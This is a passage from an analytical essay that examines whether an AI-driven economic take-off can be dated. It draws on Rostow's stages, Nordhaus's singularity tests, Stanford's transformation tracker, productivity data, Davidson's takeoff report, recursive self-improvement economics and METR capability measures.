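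Forecasts vary as well. In February 2026, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* put planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at around $650 billion. Four months later, the figures in Wachter and Wachter for the same four firms added up to $690 billion. Axios also warns against translating company spending directly into GDP. Imports are one reason. If an American firm buys $100 million of servers containing $70 million of imported chips and parts, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by only $30 million.

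Finally, some of the increase comes from higher prices. Computers had been getting cheaper for decades, but the National Memo column reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. When a firm pays more for the same chips, its investment rises in dollar terms but it gets no more computing power.

### Railways and telecommunications

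American telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, according to the estimate Wachter and Wachter use. The five AI firms' investment was just below that share in 2025 and should be well above it in 2026. The economic historian B. R. Mitchell estimated in 1964 that British railway investment peaked at roughly 7% of national income in 1847, about three times the forecast AI share.

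Neither boom gives a good date for a take-off. The railway boom peaked about 25 years after growth in British output per head reached 1% a year, though shortly before the decades in which railways added most to growth. In the United States, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed at the time, and the faster productivity growth of those years later faded. An observer in 1847 or 2000 could have measured the boom well without knowing which of these patterns would follow.

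AI capital is less durable than railways or fibre networks. Investors in British railways lost a great deal of money after 1847, but the track carried trains for generations, and later internet companies used spare fibre cheaply. If AI firms stopped investing and their capital lost a quarter of its value each year, less than a third would be left after four years. Apart from buildings and power connections, a failed AI boom would leave much less for later users.

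### From spending to expected productivity

Wachter and Wachter think AI spending is informative even though total investment has hardly moved. They reason that the five firms would destroy value unless they expected profits to grow along with their capital, so the amount they spend shows how much more productive the firms believe AI has become. The Federal Reserve notes that general purpose technologies typically bring heavy investment before measurable productivity gains.

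In the model, a firm adds capital until the last unit earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return that investors require. If productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor *m*, and nothing else changes, the amount of capital worth owning also rises by *m*. Let *K* be AI capital before the boom and *δ* the share that wears out each year. The firms replace old capital and expand to *mK* in the first year, then replace worn-out capital for three more years. Their total investment over the four years is

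*I* = *K*(*δ* + *m* − 1 + 3*δm*)

With *K* at $620 billion, *δ* at 0.25 and total investment of $2,452 billion for 2024–27, *m* comes to about 2.7.

That total includes an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, because none of the firms had issued formal guidance for that year. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, *m* would be about 2.4. The result also assumes that everything the firms spent in 2022 was AI investment. If half of it was for other purposes and that half stayed constant, AI capital started from a much smaller base and *m* would be about 4.4. So 2.7 is a rough figure even if the reasoning behind it is right.

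It applies only to AI capital, as Jessica Wachter explains in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of conference call on AI investment*, but people have also misread it as a forecast for the whole economy. In the model, the AI sector produced about 3% of output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as productive eventually raises GDP by only about 5%.

To get larger effects, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. The table gives the results.

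| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030, % | Average extra growth, points a year | AI share of output, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4 | 0.8 | 8 |
| One | 50% | 19.7 | 2.8 | 19 |
| Two | 25% | 58.2 | 8.3 | 39 |

The 50% probability was chosen because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will happen. Investment data therefore support only the first row. Even that is far above economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

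The extra growth in the first row would also be very hard to see in national statistics. Because American growth fluctuates, an increase of 0.8 percentage points in the annual rate would take about 25 years to detect, and in this scenario the extra growth has mostly ended by 2030. An increase of 2.8 points would take about two years to detect.

The main weakness of the argument is that the firms may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter accept that their method identifies the productivity gain managers believe in, and that the spending could be a bubble like the one in optical fibre. Conard (2026) cites an estimate by Allianz Research that the gap between growth in AI investment and growth in AI sales is nearly 46%, wider than the 32% gap during the telecommunications bust of 2001. One would expect such a gap in a bubble, but also in the early years of a technology that pays off later.

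Firms could also overinvest even if they are right about the technology. If one winner takes most of the market, each firm may build as though it will win, and together they build too much. Wachter and Wachter tested this by treating each firm in turn as the sole survivor. The productivity gain needed to justify its spending then ranged from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so even the winner would need a large gain. All five could still be too optimistic.

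Their method cannot date the productivity gain either. They assume the gain happened before 2024 and treat the spending as a response. That fits Rostow's later view of investment as partly a result of growth. The start of an investment boom therefore shows when firms changed their minds, which may be well before or after the technology improved.

### Is AI a leading sector?

Rostow's second condition is that one or more substantial manufacturing industries grow at a high rate. AI's growth is easily high enough, and although AI is not a manufacturing industry, neither were railways. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $6 billion in 2024, by its own figures. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that this had passed $40 billion. Reuters reported the same month, citing an unnamed source, that the annualised revenue of Anthropic,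 which makes the Claude models, had passed $65 billion. The British cotton industry grew far more slowly, even in its fastest decade.

Whether the industry is substantial depends on which firms are counted. The two companies' combined revenue of about $105 billion is a third of 1% of American GDP, and their value added is smaller, because they pay other firms for computing and sell to customers worldwide. Even if all that revenue were American value added and had appeared in a single year, it would have contributed only about 0.3 percentage points to growth. The AI sector in Wachter and Wachter's model is about ten times as large, because it includes the capital and output of the cloud computing firms. Adding the cloud firms' revenue to that of the two companies would count some of it twice, since AI developers are among the cloud firms' largest customers.

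At present AI affects growth more through construction than through its own sales. Real GDP grew 2.2% over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, and Wachter and Wachter attribute about a fifth of that growth, or about 0.4 percentage points, to AI investment. All private investment contributed 0.35 points to growth in 2025, and more in 2024, according to FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*. The periods differ slightly, but AI investment evidently grew while much other investment shrank.

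In the third quarter of 2026, investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in information processing equipment and 9.6% in software, according to the first official estimate, reported by Boston 25 News. Four weeks later, the government raised its estimate of total economic growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because AI and software investment was stronger than first estimated (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That revision was about twice AI's contribution to growth in 2025, so a first estimate for a single quarter is poor evidence that AI has started to lead the economy.

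A leading sector should also make its suppliers grow. AI does this for chipmakers, but many of them are abroad. The National Memo column puts the real trade deficit at an annual rate of $1,320 billion in the third quarter, close to the record, and attributes it mostly to imported computer chips. Britain's cotton industry bought all its raw material abroad and still became a leading sector, so imports do not disqualify AI. They do reduce its effect on other American industries.

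Demand for power will probably grow more at home, though estimates of how much vary widely. In the scenario with no further jumps, Wachter and Wachter expect AI capital worth $1,763 billion after 2030. They assume that each gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $12.5 billion, so this capital would provide 141 gigawatts. That is equivalent to about 30% of average American electricity use, although some of the capacity would be abroad. They also cite an estimate of up to $40 billion per gigawatt, at which the same capital would provide only 44.

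Much of the demand for this capacity comes from AI developers. The estimate that Amazon will spend $285 billion in 2027 rests partly on commitments to supply 2 gigawatts of capacity to OpenAI and 5 to Anthropic. If those two companies could not sell enough AI services or raise enough money, Amazon would have built more capacity than its customers could pay for. A railway company in the 1840s took a similar risk when it ordered rails for a line with few passengers.

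AI meets Rostow's second condition as he worded it, because it is growing very fast and investment in it is already large. But the American personal computer industry could have passed the same test in the 1980s, and it did not start a take-off. It is still unclear whether AI will lead the wider economy. That depends mainly on what firms outside the AI industry do with it.

### Institutions and the use of AI

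Rostow's third criterion is a political, social and institutional framework that exists, or quickly emerges, to exploit the new industry. The United States has had courts, capital markets, universities and large corporations for well over a century. If those are enough, the country met the criterion long before computers existed, so it cannot help date an AI take-off. If AI needs new institutions, Rostow's theory does not specify which.

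Electricity raised productivity most after firms reorganised work around it, and AI may do the same, which is a reason to look inside firms. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed these figures in August 2026. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI in under five years. Electric motors took about two decades to go from under 5% to half of the mechanical power in American factories.

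However, the motor figures count horsepower, which shows how much of the work electricity was doing, while the Census figures count firms. A firm that uses AI for a few tasks therefore counts the same as one that has rebuilt its whole business around it.

Large firms are further ahead, but their profits do not yet show much change. *The state of AI in 2026*, published by McKinsey in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are self-reported, and executives may not know how much of a change in profit is due to AI. Still, if wider use were already raising profits at many more firms, the share reporting an effect would probably have risen.

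Software is a good place to look for the missing step because programmers adopted AI early. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. If the largest estimate is right, each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity. The extra activity might be going into testing, products that firms have not yet released, code of little value, or software that few people want. Waiting a few years would help only in the first two cases.

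These figures show that firms are trying AI faster than they are changing what they produce. They are not enough to determine whether Rostow's third condition is met, because nobody has specified what share of firms must reorganise, or how thoroughly. One could set a threshold, such as half of large firms reporting higher profits from AI, but 30% or 70% would be just as reasonable because there is no earlier AI take-off to test it against.

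## Do economy-wide indicators show a break from trend?

Rostow's criteria concern the causes of growth, but economists can also look for the effects. If AI were transforming production, productivity should grow faster and capital owners should receive a larger share of national income, whichever firms were responsible.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus turned this idea into a list of tests. He used "singularity" for a point after which progress in computing and AI makes economic growth speed up without limit. In practice, he counts it as reached when growth passes 20% a year. He revised the paper in 2017 and published the final article in 2021, and he still thought the singularity was not near. The figures below are from the 2017 version.

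### When machines can replace workers

Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and information capital (such as computers and software). Each unit of capital improves at a steady rate. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with the other when their relative cost changes. An elasticity of 1 means that a 1% fall in the relative cost of capital leads firms to use 1% more capital per worker.

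| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | falls towards zero | slows to the growth rate of the workforce |
| Exactly 1 | constant | constant |
| Above 1 | rises towards 100% | rises without limit |

In the first case, computers become very cheap but firms still need people to work with them, so the shortage of people limits growth. In the last, machines eventually do nearly all the work, and growth becomes

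*g* = *h* + *sY*/*K*

where *h* is the yearly improvement in capital, *s* is the share of output that people save and invest, and *Y*/*K* is output per unit of capital. Better machines raise *Y*/*K* every year, so the growth rate keeps rising.

In Nordhaus's numerical example, the number of workers is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth passes 20% a year when the capital share reaches about 80%, and it exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing by 200% a year, although workers' share of income is approaching zero. A falling capital share would therefore be evidence against an approaching singularity, but rising wages would not.

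The timing depends heavily on the elasticity, *σ*. In a model of this kind, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to effective capital per worker (quantity times quality) raised to the power (*σ* − 1)/*σ*. That ratio has to rise sixfold for the capital share to go from 40%, roughly its level when Nordhaus wrote, to 80%. The table shows how much effective capital per worker has to grow for this to happen. The last column assumes steady growth of 15% a year, although growth would speed up in the full model.

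| Elasticity | Necessary increase in effective capital per worker | Years at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 360 million-fold | 141 |
| 1.25 | 7,800-fold | 64 |
| 1.5 | 216-fold | 38 |
| 2 | 36-fold | 26 |

Economists don't know which row applies, or whether any does. Nordhaus found that estimates of the elasticity for the whole American economy are close to 1, and that the data cannot reliably distinguish them from 1. The elasticity for information capital alone seems to be above 1, though perhaps not for equipment since 2000.

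### Nordhaus's six tests

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found for the United States | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | close to 1 | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | negative |
| Capital share rises | up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | positive |
| Capital-output ratio rises faster and faster | slow fall since 1960 | negative |
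| Information capital's share of all capital rises | slow rise | positive |
| Hidden productivity gains from computing | no broad rise in TFP growth outside the computing industries | negative |

The last test addresses a common complaint that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. If computers were improving much faster than statisticians recorded, firms in other industries would appear to get more output from the same inputs, so their measured TFP would rise.

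Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive tests to see when each share would reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his example. The capital share would reach it in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital's share would take more than a century.

He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were quickly becoming cheaper. Such a shift would give the fastest-improving industries more weight in total growth, as cotton gained weight in British industry. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, spending shifted slightly the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

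Nordhaus was right that nothing in the data before 2015 suggested a singularity was near. His projected dates are much less reliable, and he called such projections a primitive exercise. They extend the trends from before 2015 in a straight line, so they don't allow for a later jump in what computers can do. The elasticity could also change as AI learns to do more kinds of work, and the table above shows how much difference that would make.

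### The Stanford tracker

*Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), by a Stanford Digital Economy Lab team that includes the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, develops Nordhaus's list into twelve indicators that are updated monthly. They are part of the lab's AI Economic Indicators, which launched on 10 June 2026. The lab first called this part the Takeoff Tracker, then renamed it the Transformation Tracker. It defines transformation as a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

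The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution and hidden productivity gains because nobody publishes timely, consistent estimates of them. It also dropped the capital-output ratio because a transformation could move it either way. It added output growth, real interest rates, energy use and a measure of the labour used across a product's whole supply chain.

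These were the readings on 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation | The lab's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of income | strong | continues its upward trend |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | strong | continues its upward trend |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | mild | back to the levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research | mild | rising again since the pandemic |
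| Ten-year real interest rate | mild | high, but not decisively outside its past range |
| Growth in electricity generation | mild | slightly above average |
| Growth in output, TFP and labour productivity (three indicators) | neutral | no break from the past |
| Capital share along the supply chain, for electronics and for the highest sector (two indicators) | neutral | flat, or slightly falling for electronics |
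| Growth in primary energy use | neutral | around its average |

The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

### How an old trend becomes strong evidence

To classify a reading, the lab first fits a straight line to an indicator's history, typically from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates thousands of paths the indicator might have taken after 2019 by chance alone, allowing for the tendency of one high reading to follow another. It compares the latest one-year average with those paths. A reading at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, one between the 80th and 95th is mild evidence, one between the 20th and 80th is neutral, and one at or below the 20th is contradictory.

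After 2019, the simulated paths centre on the line's 2010 value instead of continuing the line. An indicator that was already rising can therefore reach the strong category just by continuing to rise at the same pace.

Suppose a share has risen by exactly 0.2 percentage points a year since 1997, and the simulated values have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The cut-off for strong evidence is then about 2.5 points above the 2010 level, and the share crosses it in 2022. Someone might connect this with the release of ChatGPT that November, although the trend had not changed. If the simulations had continued the trend, the reading would have stayed neutral.

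The lab deliberately chose 2010 as its baseline so that a persistent trend would count as evidence, while an indicator that had been falling would have to recover before counting as evidence. This is a sensible way to judge how far the economy has moved since 2010, but it does not help to date the start of a change. Both of the strong readings continue older trends. Nordhaus had already found that the capital share rose faster after 2000, more than twenty years before ChatGPT was released.

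In Nordhaus's model, the capital share has to rise a long way before growth speeds up, so a strong reading for the capital share and neutral readings for output would fit the early stage of a take-off. But housing, errors in measuring income and the market power of large firms could also have raised the capital share. Before attributing the rise to AI, one would at least want to see that it has sped up since firms began using AI widely.

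Workers' share of output in American business fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). If the rest counts as capital's share, that share is now 47%. At Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2097. Despite the record low for labour, that is close to his original date, though he defined the share slightly differently.

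The number of positive readings is also weaker evidence of a break than it seems. If the twelve indicators had no trend and there had been no break, about 2.4 of them would count as mild or strong by chance, and the lab found six. The probability of six or more would be about 2% if the indicators were independent, but three of them are overlapping measures of software and information equipment, and at least two had been rising for years.

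### Why the capital-output ratio could move either way

Nordhaus treated a rising capital-output ratio as a sign of the singularity, while the lab expects the ratio to fall eventually. Both can be right because they describe different stages. Firms may build data centres years before those centres add much to output, which would raise the ratio. If AI then lets machines produce far more without extra workers, output grows faster than capital and the ratio falls.

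The same thing happens in Nordhaus's equation. When machines do nearly all the work and improve by 10% a year, output per unit of capital rises by 10% a year, so the capital-output ratio halves about every seven years. But Nordhaus measured capital in efficiency units, which count a machine that is twice as good as twice as much capital. In those units, the ratio rises towards a ceiling and levels off.

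Dropping the ratio was right because it can rise, fall or stay the same during a single transformation, depending on the stage and on how statisticians adjust for quality. It also rises in recessions, when output falls but the buildings and machines remain.

### Labour in the AI supply chain

The Industrial Revolution shows how replacing a scarce input can speed up growth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that coal made Britain less dependent on land. The British population rose by about 45% between 1750 and 1800, which under medieval conditions would have cut wages by roughly a quarter. But wages held up, and land rents stayed almost flat despite the larger population.

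Labour is the corresponding limit today, since no country can quickly double its workforce. AI could remove that limit if AI services became most of what the economy produces and the industries that supply them needed very few workers. Many people track the growth of AI sales, but research on how much labour goes into AI's supply chain has hardly begun.

The Stanford lab's network-adjusted private capital share is a useful start. It measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to capital rather than workers, across the producer and all its suppliers. The table gives an invented example for a server that sells for $100.

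| Stage | Sales | Purchases from the next stage | Wages | Income of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | $100 | $60 | $10 | $30 |
| Chipmaker | $60 | $30 | $12 | $18 |
| Materials supplier | $30 | – | $21 | $9 |
| Total | | | $43 | $57 |

The server maker looks highly automated, because capital receives $30 of the $40 of value the company adds, or 75%. Along the whole supply chain, capital receives only 57% of the value added. If methods stayed the same, making three times as many servers would require three times as many workers in total. If capital's share along the chain were 100%, machines could make more machines without any labour, and growth could continue as long as energy and materials allowed.

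The lab finds this share flat or slightly falling in electronics, so its data show no sign that the industry is becoming independent of labour. But electronics manufacturing is only part of AI's supply chain, which also includes construction, power generation and software. Also, if profits count as capital income, as they usually do, a chipmaker that raises its prices raises the share even if it replaces no workers.

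Land is also a poor guide to how quickly AI might replace labour, because land had a few main uses while people do thousands of jobs. If AI made everyone richer and they spent the money on nursing and other personal care, labour's share of income could stay high for a long time, even if data centres were highly automated.

### Interest rates

Most of the lab's indicators measure changes that have already happened. Real interest rates (rates after inflation) could move earlier because they depend partly on what people expect. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can demand a higher rate. The lab cites a 2025 paper by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish that formalises this argument. They add that a serious risk of extinction would also raise rates, since people who might not live to spend their savings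 would save less.

The standard formula is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience to consume, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and *γ* shows how strongly people want to spread their consumption evenly over time. If *γ* is 1, a two-point rise in expected growth raises the interest rate by two points. A rise in *ρ* represents the risk of extinction.

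How much interest rates rise before a take-off depends on when investors expect it. Suppose they see a 10% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% in the last year of a ten-year bond. That raises expected average growth over the ten years by only 0.28 percentage points, and the bond's interest rate by about the same amount. Ordinary changes in monetary policy or government borrowing can easily move rates by more. A take-off that was nearly certain within two or three years would be much easier to see in interest rates, but only if investors expected it.

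The lab uses the yield on inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds. The indicator's reading was neutral in the earlier version of the tracker and mild by 1 July, so the yield had probably moved only slightly to cross the 80th percentile. Such yields were above 4% in early 2000, shortly before the technology boom collapsed. Borrowing to build data centres may also raise rates, in which case the rise would reflect the investment boom itself and would not be new evidence of what investors expect from AI.

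Economists disagree about whether a take-off would raise or lower real interest rates. Nordhaus wrote in 2017 that they would fall to zero as growth accelerated. That is hard to reconcile with his own model, in which each unit of capital produces more every year and its owners receive nearly all of the output, so the return on capital should rise. The argument for higher rates is stronger, but high rates alone are weak evidence of a take-off because they have many other causes.

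### The newest productivity figures

Output per hour in American nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune, as output rose by 3.7% and hours worked by only 0.1%. Growth over the whole year was slower, at 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The yearly rate has been fairly steady. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* reported a first estimate of 1.9% for a year earlier, and the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported 2.2% for the second quarter of 2026.

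Productivity has grown faster in the current business cycle than in the previous one, at 2.2% a year since the end of 2019 against 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. But the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT was released, and the previous one includes the Great Recession. Jones's average for 1948–2013 is 2.5%, so growth of 2.2% is not unusual, though his figure covers a slightly different part of the economy.

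A difference of 0.7 percentage points also takes a long time to confirm. If yearly productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1 point, it takes about eight years for a difference that size to exceed two standard errors. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it takes 33 years. The current cycle has lasted less than seven years.

The figures keep being revised. The table gives four recent revisions to quarterly productivity growth, in percent at an annual rate. The third uses the later figure in Trading Economics' *US Labor Costs Fall Unexpectedly in Q3*.

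| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.3 | 4.1 | +0.8 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9 | 5.2 | +0.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 | +0.7 |

These changes average 0.7 points, ignoring their direction. A change of that size to one quarter's annual rate moves the level of productivity by less than 0.2%, but revisions that cover many quarters matter more. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. Together with growth in the fourth quarter, this raised average productivity growth for the current cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. A good part of the improvement over the previous cycle therefore depends on estimates of hours worked.

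### A dip before the rise

Measured productivity could fall at the start of an AI take-off. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Firms have to retrain staff and redesign their work to use a new general purpose technology well. National accounts include the hours people spend on this, but mostly leave out the value of the better organisation that results.

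Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 a year, and it assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Its recorded output falls from $10 million to $9.5 million with the same number of hours, so measured productivity drops by 5%. Three years later the five return to their old jobs and everyone produces 10% more, which raises output to $11 million. Measured productivity has then risen by almost 16% from its low point, although the true improvement is 10%. The official figures therefore understate the gain at first and overstate it later.

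In the first three years, an outsider could not tell this firm from one that was wasting five people's time. A slowdown in national productivity is ambiguous in the same way. Anyone who counts it as early evidence of a take-off needs separate evidence that the uncounted work is valuable, because otherwise every disappointing year will seem to support the theory.

American productivity has not visibly dipped since 2022, though work that national accounts leave out may still be holding it down a little. The accounts already count much of the software that firms write for themselves as investment, which limits this effect. If the share of working time that firms spend on uncounted reorganisation rose by one percentage point over four years, measured growth would be about 0.25 percentage points a year lower. That is about as large as the change in the cycle's average growth rate in March 2026.

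## Could measures of AI research date the onset before output responds?

If firms spend years reorganising before their measured output rises, AI developers' records may show a change earlier than national accounts. These records concern take-off in AI capability and AI research. In *Takeoff speeds report*, the researcher Tom Davidson calls economic measures lagging indicators because AI could acquire dangerous abilities long before it has much effect on GDP.

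### From 20% to 100% of tasks

Davidson wrote the report in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He defines a take-off as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does those tasks.

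World output was about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it went to labour, so the starting point corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year. Davidson called the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary". He thought 5% was too low because a single success such as self-driving vehicles might reach it, and 50% too high because AI might already be transforming the economy by then.

Rostow's investment thresholds of 5% and 10% were similarly arbitrary because they depended on an assumed capital-output ratio. But economists could at least estimate investment rates from old records, whereas Davidson says that most of his quantities cannot be measured straightforwardly. As a rough check, he estimated that automating 1% of cognitive tasks should add about $500 billion a year to world output. The AI market was worth $10–100 billion when he wrote, so he concluded that AI had automated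 less than 1% of these tasks. In August 2026, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was about $105 billion, a fifth of $500 billion. But revenue reflects only what customers have already bought, and AI may be able to do far more.

The choice of threshold matters less if the take-off is fast. Davidson's simulations give a median take-off time of 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. If the share of tasks rises evenly from 20% to 100%, moving the starting threshold by ten percentage points moves the start by about four months in a 2.9-year take-off and about nineteen months in a 12.5-year one.

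The speed of an AI take-off depends heavily on how much AI helps with research. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) as training AI to do 20% of them. With his best-guess inputs, developers would take about 12 years to close that gap without AI's help, and about 5 years with it.

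### When the loop sustains itself

When AI helps researchers build better AI, it creates a feedback loop, but progress can still slow down. For progress to keep speeding up on its own, each improvement has to raise research effort enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write this condition as a product of three terms, here called *r*, *e* and *c*:

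*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

- *r* is the return to research: the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is lower when new ideas are harder to find.
- *e* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point of AI capability.
- *c* is the number of points of capability that developers gain when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1.

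Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same capability. Research effort combines human researchers, AI systems and the computing power for experiments. Capability is the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so *r* is 1. They estimate *c* at about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To satisfy the condition, *e* has to exceed 1/6.5, which means research effort has to rise by more than about 15% with each extra point.

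They then estimate the past value of *e*. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three terms only about 0.56.

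Suppose researchers double algorithmic efficiency and gain 4.5 points. At 9% a point, research effort rises by about 48%, but it would have to double to keep progress at the same rate. If the rate of progress is proportional to effort, it falls by about a quarter each time efficiency doubles, unless developers add people or computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which supports the conclusion. But the 9% is an average since early 2025, so the newest models could be adding more per point.

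The conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table uses several estimates of this rate that Cunningham and colleagues list, and keeps their other assumptions.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, 9% a point would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation helps identify what to measure, but it cannot yet date when the loop becomes self-sustaining.

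### Two meanings of "self-sustained"

Economic historians call growth self-sustained if it continues without the special push that started it, even if the rate is steady and people keep adding machines and workers. Cunningham and colleagues set a much stricter test, which requires AI progress to speed up even if the number of researchers, the supply of training compute and other outside inputs stop growing.

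The American economy would probably fail that test, because studies of industries from farming to semiconductors suggest that steady progress takes more and more research effort. AI could likewise transform the world economy without meeting the stricter condition, if developers kept adding people and chips.

The test is also hard to apply directly because developers keep adding inputs. Training compute, for example, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. To find out what would happen if it stopped growing, researchers have to estimate the three terms separately or wait for a compute shortage.

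A loop that meets the condition today may stop doing so. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total efficiency rises by only about 80%, and even an infinite improvement in that process could only double it. This would produce a growth spurt, which observers would struggle to distinguish from a lasting acceleration, as economic historians do.

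AI research might also speed up without the rest of the economy doing so. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate alone, because AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer. Physical limits could also hold back output. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold until capital or technology also grows. An onset dated from AI research may therefore come decades before output responds, or output may not respond at all.

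### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, tests AI models on tasks for which it has estimated how long skilled people need. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

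Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted scores that had been left out. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. This looks like a break in the trend, but it does not by itself date the start of a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because capabilities can also accelerate when people find a better method.

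The measure also has an upper limit. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a newsletter article, explains that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check, and that estimates near the limit are especially noisy. If progress sped up sharply after Mythos Preview, METR could not detect it with its existing tasks.

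Even with enough tasks, someone would have to choose how long a horizon counts as the onset. A working week of 40 hours and a working month of about 167 hours are both natural choices. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach the second about eight months after the first.

### How much of the work AI does

AI developers also publish figures on their own use of AI. The figures below come from Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Willison (2026) and Tom's Hardware.

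| Measure | Compiled by | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Working hours of AI agents | Anthropic | below human hours until March 2026 | above human hours from March 2026 |
| Median researcher's daily spending on AI | OpenAI | near zero, February 2026 | about $600, late August 2026 |
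| Share of new code that AI generates and engineers approve | Google | 50%, autumn 2025 | 75%, April 2026 |

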